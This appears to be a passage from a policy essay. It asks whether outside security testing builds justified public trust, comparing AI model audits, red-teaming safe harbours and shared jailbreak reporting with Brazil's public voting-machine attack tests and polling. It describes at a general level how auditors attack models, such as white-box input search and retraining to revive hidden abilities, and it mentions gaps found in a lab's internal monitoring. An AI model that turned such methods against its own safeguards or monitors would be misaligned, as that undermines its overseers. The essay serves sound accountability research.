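The American institute has become less independent and less open. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of a September 2026 order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier,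 two White House officials had been invited to help manage the institute.

By November, the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports. It had earlier published unflattering results about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a government can publish bad news about a foreign company and withhold it about a domestic one, the published results give a distorted picture even when each is accurate.

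The institute's tests may still make models safer by finding serious flaws and persuading developers to fix them. But the tests give the public a reason to trust a model only if the public learns something about the results.

### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that a tester's conclusions depend on how much of the system the tester can see. They distinguish several levels of access, most of which concern the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built, tested and used the model.

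| Access | What the tester receives | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the tester's own queries | That a failure exists, if a query triggers it |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | The same, often with fewer queries |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to retrain it | How it withstands stronger attacks, and what abilities its safeguards may hide |
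| De facto white-box | White-box tests through a controlled connection, without a copy of the weights | Nearly the same as with white-box access |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, internal documents and the company's own test results | Where problems came from, and how the developer responded to them |

Black-box testers, like anyone running an attack test, can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. White-box testers can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, instead of guessing. They can also retrain a copy on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. The retraining test matters if a company lets customers retrain the model, or if someone might steal the weights.

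Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users' political views. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which liberals and conservatives receive the same answers, but the next conversation might be different. A white-box tester can check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish between the two groups. If they don't, the model is unlikely to treat the groups differently, though the tester's tools might fail to detect a distinction that is there. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to apply the most thorough ones to large models.

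Internal documents may be just as useful as the weights. A tester who knows what the company has already tried can try something else. The documents can also show whether managers knew about a problem before release, which querying the model cannot reveal.

In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring after testing it with deep access. OpenAI announced the same month that it had widened the monitoring's coverage. Participants in an ordinary bounty or public exercise would not have had the access needed to test that monitoring.

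*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box tests, arguing that they provide concrete evidence of how a system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when testers need more. Casper and colleagues disagree with the paper about how much reassurance a tester can draw from finding no problems, though they do not dispute that queries are useful.

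In the Bayesian example, the chance of a serious flaw was still about 44% after a clean result on the weak test, but only 9% after a clean result on the strong one. Readers can't tell which figure is closer to the truth unless they know what access the testers had. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state the testers' access and methods. Companies could disclose both without revealing any flaws.

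### Leaks and trade secrets

Companies have serious reasons to limit access. A competitor could profit from their training methods, and a thief who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model without supervision. Even partial information can be risky, because an outsider might reconstruct some of the weights from certain internal calculations. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which a company can object to a particular request and a third party settles the dispute.

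They propose several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Testers could connect remotely and run experiments on the company's computers without being able to copy the model. For the deepest access, they could visit a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could impose penalties for leaks, as they do for financial auditors, who must also follow legal rules on conflicts of interest.

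Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the danger to about the level that companies already accept from their own employees. Some employees may be a greater risk, since competitors often try to hire them. The comparison is reasonable for a few vetted specialists but not for hundreds of members of the public, so it is hard to offer deep access while letting anyone take part.

Secure rooms can also weaken a test. The TSE lets participants read its source code under supervision, but its limits on copying and tools have slowed the work. An AI company could offer a secure room with software too poor for a thorough review and still claim to have given full access. Some of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access. Companies are entitled to point out this interest, but it does not make the technical argument wrong.

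### Protection for uninvited researchers

Bounties and agreements help researchers a company has agreed to work with. Others may breach a company's terms of use just by testing its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

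Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for up to 90 days.

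One objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This works fairly well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company's automatic systems have to decide at once whether a suspicious request comes from a researcher or a criminal. The proposal would therefore let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or have independent reviewers check suspensions afterward.

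A company's promise could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and some material is illegal to generate even for research. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidance on such cases.

The evidence of harm to research comes partly from informal conversations among people who already do this work. People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, which would exaggerate the problem. But the conversations left out anyone who had been scared away from the work entirely, which would understate it.

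Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. In 2024, several already had safe harbours for traditional security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact limits remained unclear.

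By May 2026, Anthropic (2026) had moved its programme for reporting security flaws into its bug bounty on HackerOne. The old programme's listing confirmed a safe harbour for security research, but its separate entry for AI research was blank. This does not mean Anthropic refused to protect AI research, but researchers who might lose their accounts would want a clear answer.

### Reporting one flaw to several companies

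A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, yet each company has its own reporting system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases. Nine provided for public disclosure and eight shared reports with other organizations, but only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while one from the research organization MITRE had 53.

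Many AI researchers did not know these channels existed. Others knew of several and asked which to use. Some people post jailbreaks on social media, which alerts every company at once, but also potential attackers.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form that lets a researcher describe a flaw once and send the report to several developers and public registries. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try the form on flaws they had already found. Developers wanted more detail than most existing forms collect, such as the exact model version and the product through which the researcher reached it. People reporting flaws wanted fewer questions, so the form asks for some details only when they are relevant.

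The Swiss experience supports shared reporting. Researchers found a flaw in Switzerland's voting system that was also present in an Australian system. A bounty that rewards only flaws in one company's products gives researchers no reason to check whether other companies' products have the same flaws. However, each additional recipient of an unrepaired jailbreak is another possible source of a leak. FLARE-AI lets reporters choose the recipients, or download the report and send it themselves.

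Advising on the form does not commit companies to repairing flaws faster. The best evidence of success would be a comparison of how long flaws last with and without shared reports.

### Legal duties

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for the most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

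The code also requires signatories to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against those who follow its conditions. A company can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days, unless publication would substantially increase a serious risk. These terms are close to Longpre's safe harbour, although they protect only evaluators who meet the conditions. The exception for unsuitable evaluators could become a loophole if companies set the standard for suitability unreasonably high.

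California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside testing, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders had tested the model, though disclosing this might be embarrassing.

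The president's AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. This may expose failures after they occur, but it doesn't require testing beforehand. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has also reached an accord with six developers under which the industry may set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but the companies, like the TSE, would help set the standards for judging their own work.

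### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some findings would help attackers even after the company had fixed its model. VandeHei reports that since mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they might be able to with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

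On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

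The companies did not announce a pause. They endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also defended their tests as normal practice, because "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The same principle justifies a public attack exercise. But the attempts can give the public a reason for trust only if a credible source reports the results. Here, the reports come from the companies that made the discoveries and a government that helped decide what to disclose.

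The secrecy is easy to defend in this case. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no company can remove them with a quick update. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to others, and full publication would help attackers before that switch is complete. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organizations will probably take longer.

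But the state also has its own interests. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other countries' codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. An outsider cannot tell which of these jobs mattered more when the administration asked the companies to pause. The NSA later publicly urged organizations to replace the vulnerable cryptography and issued guidance on how to do so. This is some evidence of good faith, because an agency that cared only about exploiting the weaknesses would have had little reason to do it.

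A similar but less dramatic conflict can arise when a government uses a company's model or wants the domestic industry to succeed, since either gives it a reason to keep an embarrassing result private. The unpublished report on the 2024 Arlington exercise may be an example.

### Accountability without full publication

A public summary can leave out the details of an attack and still be useful. It could give the model's version, the testers' level of access, the hours they worked, the number and severity of the findings, how many findings the company had repaired, and how many repairs had survived a retest. The joint statement on cryptography did one important thing well by telling people which standards remained safe to adopt. But a summary's reliability depends on its author. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

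Releasing findings after a delay would allow them to be checked later. A fixed delay, such as the 90 days common in security research, suits flaws that a company can repair by itself, but it is too short for weaknesses in cryptography that much of the internet may depend on. The release date could instead depend on when the repair is finished, with a final deadline that only an independent body could extend. Without that deadline, a company could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. The testers should also deposit the full report with a third party at the start of the delay, so that nobody can secretly change it before publication.

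If some details can never be released safely, an independent witness could examine the full evidence in secret and say publicly whether the summary was fair. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already do something similar. The witness would need enough expertise to understand the findings and enough access to notice omissions. Neither the company nor the agency that wants secrecy should be able to choose or dismiss the witness.

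The witness must also be free to disagree publicly. Brazil's evaluators could contradict the court's staff because the court had to publish both reports. A witness at an AI company could do the same without revealing anything dangerous, for example by stating that the summary understates the severity of two findings. If the company could block that statement, the witness's approval would mean nothing, because the public would hear the same reassurance whatever the evidence showed.

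No existing body fits this role perfectly. The American institute has the technical access but now works closely with the White House. The British institute does not answer to the White House, but it cannot examine a model that a developer withholds. Independent evaluators can be more outspoken, though they may worry that they will lose access to the next model if they publish a harsh report. A joint panel with members from several of these groups would be harder for any one company or government to silence, and each member could have the right to publish a short dissent.

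## Whether such tests change what the public believes

An honest report on a good test helps the public decide whom to trust only if people hear about it and adjust their confidence accordingly. Brazil is the natural place to look for this effect, because the TSE has held public tests since 2009 and pollsters have asked Brazilians whether their elections are honest.

### Polls on Brazil's elections

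*Brazil's Voting Machines Keep No Paper Trail* (Fonseca, July 2026) reported that 43% of people in a 2025 poll distrusted the machines. A limited search did not identify the pollster, the question wording, the sample or the dates, and the figure means little without them. For example, if respondents could say they trusted the machines a lot, a little or not at all, a journalist could count those who answered "a little" as either trusting or distrusting them. The poll probably also predates the latest attack week, held in the first days of December 2025.

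The head of the polling company Ideia said in August 2026 that Brazilians do not trust electronic voting machines, according to TV Cultura's *"Brasileiros não confiam nas urnas eletrônicas", diz CEO do Instituto IDEIA*. A remark this general cannot be used in a series tracking trust over time either.

A limited search found comparable figures only from the pollster Quaest, which asked after each of the last two presidential elections whether the vote had been clean and fair or rigged.

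| Answer | December 2022 | 30 October–2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and fair | 64% | 61% |
| Rigged | 29% | 30% |
| Don't know or no answer | 7% | 9% |

The 2026 poll had 2,004 respondents and a margin of error of two points (Macia, 2026, in *Quaest*). If the earlier sample was about the same size, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about three points, so the small fall in confidence may be due to chance. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won both elections, against President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022 and Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator, in 2026. Because the same political camp lost both times, the comparison is fairer than it would be if the winner had changed.

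The TSE held the attack weeks of two more editions between these polls, yet opinion hardly moved. Quaest, however, asked about the election as a whole, not the machines. Someone may distrust the machines in general but believe that this particular result was right, or trust them and still consider the election unfair. An attack exercise has no bearing on some complaints about fairness. In the 2026 runoff, for instance, the election authorities kept the polls open two extra hours because of public transport problems, and senators disagreed about that decision, according to Senado Federal's *Senadores repercutem carta de Flávio Bolsonaro nos Estados Unidos* (2026).

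### Why the trend cannot show the tests' effect

Opinion could have stayed flat because the tests had no effect, or because they raised confidence by five points while politicians' attacks on the system lowered it by five. Two national polls cannot show which explanation is right, because there is no group of Brazilian voters outside the testing programme to compare against.

The timing of the tests makes their effect on public trust harder to judge. The TSE holds its Confirmation Test a few months before an election, just as politicians step up their campaigns. SecurityWeek's *Hired ‘Hackers’ Try, and Fail, to Invade Brazil Vote System* reports that this retest normally attracts little attention but became much more important in 2022 because Bolsonaro was casting doubt on the machines. The best-publicized tests may therefore coincide with the lowest trust, even if the publicity raises it.

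Winning or losing also has a large effect on confidence. After the 2020 US presidential election, confidence in the national count rose from 61% to 88% among Donald Trump's opponents and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters, according to earlier research cited in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025). Both groups were judging the same election, so a change in the quality of the voting system cannot explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. A test would need a very large effect to be noticeable against swings of that size.

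### The tests in the 2022 campaign

TSE officials cited the 2022 retest as reassurance. Julio Valente da Costa, then the court's technology secretary, said no attack had changed the destination of a vote. He also said the purpose of the test was "for us to rest assured", which suggests it was meant to reassure the court as well as voters.

The article's headline mentions only that the attacks failed, though its text notes that five of the 29 methods tried the previous November had caused minor interference. It also calls the participants "hired", although the TSE recruits them through an open call. A reader who saw only the headline would know that a test had taken place, but very little about how good it was.

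The article's better evidence comes from Carlos Alberto da Silva, who teaches data security at the Federal University of Mato Grosso do Sul. He and a student had found that the voting machine's audio output could endanger the secrecy of the vote. After the retest, he told the Associated Press that the TSE, Brazil's electoral court, had resolved the problem. This is more convincing than the same statement from the court, because he had found the flaw and had less reason to play it down.

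Neither SecurityWeek nor The Brazilian Report links Bolsonaro's election claims to a finding from the Public Security Test. SecurityWeek reports that he claimed to have won the 2018 election in the first round and sometimes said he had proof of fraud, but never presented any. In 2021 he suggested that the next election might not go ahead unless Congress changed the voting system.

Aranha and other technical critics documented specific flaws under test conditions and asked for a record that voters could check. Their work shows that some kinds of fraud might have been possible, but it is not evidence that anyone committed fraud. The TSE can therefore reject Bolsonaro's fraud claims and still owe these critics a detailed answer.

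The Brazilian Report notes that accusations against the voting machines lost momentum after Bolsonaro did better than expected in the first round of the 2022 election. The machines had not changed, so the accusations probably depended more on the election result than on any new information about security.

On the day of the runoff, the Federal Accounts Court announced that it had compared the printed totals from more than 4,100 machines, covering over 5.8 million votes, with the official first-round results and found no discrepancies. This is strong evidence that officials added up those machines' totals correctly, but not that each machine had recorded its voters' choices correctly.

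A Defense Ministry report published after the election found no support for Bolsonaro's fraud claims, according to Carey and colleagues. His supporters still camped outside military bases, and on 8 January 2023 protesters broke into Congress. The tests and audits failed to persuade some of the most determined doubters, although they may have reassured less committed people.

### The disputes of 2026

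Oliveira (2026) reports in *Direita troca voto impresso e mira mudanças na apuração* that in June 2026 Bolsonaro's party postponed its campaign for printed votes and prepared proposals on how the TSE counts votes. This moved the dispute away from the technical critics' main concern, the lack of a paper record that voters can check.

In July, Flávio Bolsonaro made further remarks about the voting system to foreign diplomats. The TSE responded within days by restating its safeguards, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE reafirma mecanismos de segurança das urnas eletrônicas após críticas* (2026). The United States also planned to send delegations to question the integrity of the voting machines, according to a report linked in Terra's *Movimentos de Argentina e EUA acendem alerta sobre atuação na eleição* (2026).

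The compendium of the TSE's latest test was due on 31 July and could have given officials new evidence about specific repairs during this dispute, but a limited search found no sign that it was published.

In the first round, on 4 October, the national count stopped advancing for about 40 minutes, and rumours of hacking spread. Nunes Marques, the TSE's president, denied that there had been an attack and blamed data congestion, but acknowledged that the court did not yet know whether another problem had caused it, according to Lima (2026), in *Kassio rechaça ataque hacker e afasta suspeita de interferência estrangeira*. The Public Security Test's rules exclude the system that adds up the national result, so officials could not cite failed attempts by outside testers to break into it.

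Lula won the runoff three weeks later. Flávio Bolsonaro, by then in the United States, released a letter questioning the result. Holanda, Portela and colleagues (2026) report in *TSE, partidos e até aliados de Flávio Bolsonaro defendem resultado das urnas* that he had earlier declared himself president-elect before backing down. The court, political parties and some of his own allies defended the result.

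Jornal de Brasília's *Carta de Flávio Bolsonaro mente sobre 'fraude eleitoral' e distorce fatos* (2026) calls the claims of electoral fraud in Flávio Bolsonaro's letter false. TARDE's *Flávio Bolsonaro recua de carta, mas mantém suspeitas sobre eleição* (2026) reports that by 6 November he had backed away from the letter but was still suspicious about the election.

In the Quaest poll, 59% disapproved of his challenge to the result and 34% approved, compared with 61% and 34% for his father's challenge in 2022. Two more editions of the test had not visibly reduced the share of Brazilians who approved of such a challenge.

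### Experiments on explaining safeguards

Experiments can do what the polls cannot, because researchers decide at random who receives the information. Carey and colleagues ran three of them, two in the United States and one in Brazil. Participants in the first two read an introduction and four short articles, which fell into one of three groups:

- Some people read statements from the losing candidate's own allies that the election had been legitimate.
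- Others read explanations of how officials protect elections, together with a warning that they might hear false claims. Carey and colleagues call this "prebunking", since it aims to answer a false claim in advance.
- A comparison group read about unrelated subjects, such as cooking and hiking in the American version.

The first experiment took place just before the US midterm elections of November 2022, with 3,772 participants. The second took place in Brazil in late February 2023, with 2,949 participants. Its explanations of safeguards came from the TSE.

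| Group and measure | Unrelated articles | Allies' statements | Explained safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Joe Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| US Republicans: the same | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Brazil: confident in the 2026 election | 58.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Brazil, the third of participants warmest toward Bolsonaro: confident in the 2022 election | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
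| Brazil: believed false statements about the election | 29.4% | 27.3% | 23.6% |

In Brazil, explaining the safeguards raised confidence in the 2022 election by almost seven points, and by about eight among Bolsonaro's warmest supporters. These are useful gains for a few minutes of reading, but more than 70% of those supporters still lacked confidence afterward. The allies' statements raised overall confidence by about as much, but the explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing belief in fraud and helping people tell true statements from false ones.

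The Brazilian participants read statements from allies including Flávio Bolsonaro, who had affirmed his father's defeat. Less than four years later, he challenged his own election defeat. An endorsement like his can lose its value quickly, but a description of a safeguard remains useful as long as the safeguard exists.

The evidence on how long these effects last is mixed and comes only from the United States. Carey and colleagues questioned the American participants again in December 2022 and January 2023. By then, the allies' statements had almost no detectable effect. The explanations still reduced some beliefs about fraud, but the researchers do not report a lasting increase in confidence in the count. Only 54% of the participants remained by January, which made small effects harder to detect. The Brazilian participants answered only one survey, so nobody knows how long their extra confidence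 lasted.

The third experiment, in January 2023, tested whether the warning about false claims was necessary. American participants read about safeguards with or without the warning. Belief in false statements was 19.5% in the comparison group, 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% without it. Overall confidence hardly differed between groups, perhaps because it was above 84% in all of them.

The explanations without the warning detectably changed five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud, while those with the warning detectably changed none. But the two versions differed clearly on only one of the six, so the results are weak evidence that the warning does harm and better evidence that the explanations work without it. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, says in Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) that prebunking works because it gives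 people new facts about how officials secure elections.

This is mildly encouraging for organizers of attack exercises, who have many such facts to offer. One of the four American articles on safeguards explained that voting systems must pass official testing and certification, but its separate effect is unknown because the experiments tested whole sets of articles.

### Reaching people who doubt the system

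The participants also paid unusually close attention. They had to stay on each page for at least ten seconds and answer a question about it, and those who got it wrong had to read the article again. They also saw no reply from a politician. A voter scrolling past a headline about the Public Security Test gets much less information and may see an accusation of fraud right after it.

The people organizers most want to reach may not see the information. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, combined survey answers with records of people's online activity. They found that most Trump supporters encountered little material of any kind about election fraud around the 2020 and 2022 elections. If doubters in Brazil behave similarly, few will open the TSE's reports.

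If explaining a test raised confidence by seven points, as the Brazilian articles did, but only one voter in ten read the explanation, national confidence would rise by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of the Quaest polls. A test could therefore persuade hundreds of thousands of people without visibly changing the national figures.

The content of the message matters too. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) reports that correcting false fraud claims about the 2022 election for governor of Arizona had no impact on people's broader beliefs about election integrity. Announcing the repair of one obscure component may likewise correct a specific belief without changing anyone's general view. Explaining how outsiders choose their attacks, who judges them and what happens after a success may work better, since this resembles the explanations of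 safeguards that succeeded in Brazil.

### Whether people notice the quality of a test

None of these experiments varied the quality of a safeguard, so they cannot show whether people respond to a good test or just to hearing that a test took place. This matters more than the size of the effect, because if a description of a superficial test would have raised confidence by the same seven points, the increase would not be a sign of justified trust, even if the machine happened to be sound.

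The findings about elections may not apply to AI. People's confidence in an election depends heavily on whether their side won, and AI models have no equivalent of a losing side. People who use a chatbot every day may also rely more on their own experience than on a report about outside testing.

A better experiment could describe a chatbot to several thousand people and tell them that half of all comparable chatbots have a certain serious flaw. A comparison group would learn nothing more. Everyone else would read that outsiders had attacked the chatbot and found no such flaw, but the descriptions of the test would differ in two ways:

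- In the strong test, participants had found nine out of ten known flaws that the organizers had planted in a copy of the system. In the weak test, they had found two out of ten.
- In half of the descriptions, thousands of people had registered for the test. In the other half, only a few dozen had.

Readers would then estimate the chance that the chatbot still had the serious flaw. If planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones, Bayes' rule gives about 9% after the strong test and 44% after the weak one. Few people would give exactly these answers, but those who understood the difference should be much more reassured by the strong test. If both tests reassured people equally, people would be responding only to the fact that a test took place. If the number of registrations reassured them more than the number of planted flaws found, organizers would have a reason to advertise turnout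 instead of improving their tests.

O'Neill is right to be wary of relying on what people say, so researchers should also observe what they do. They could let participants choose between the chatbot's advice and a slower but reliable source, with a small payment for a correct answer. To detect a five-point difference in the share choosing the chatbot, they would need roughly 1,500 people in each of the five groups. The Brazilian experiment had just under 1,000 in each of its three groups, enough to detect a difference of about six points by the same calculation. A second survey a month later, after half of the participants had read a politician's attack on the test, would show whether the effect holds in more realistic conditions.

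Another group should read that outsiders found a serious flaw, the company repaired it, and the same people then failed to break the repaired version. If this history frightens people more than a clean result from a weak test does, a company or government will be reluctant to publish it. Organizers would then face a conflict between running an informative test and a reassuring one, and it would be unwise to let them judge their own success by opinion polls.
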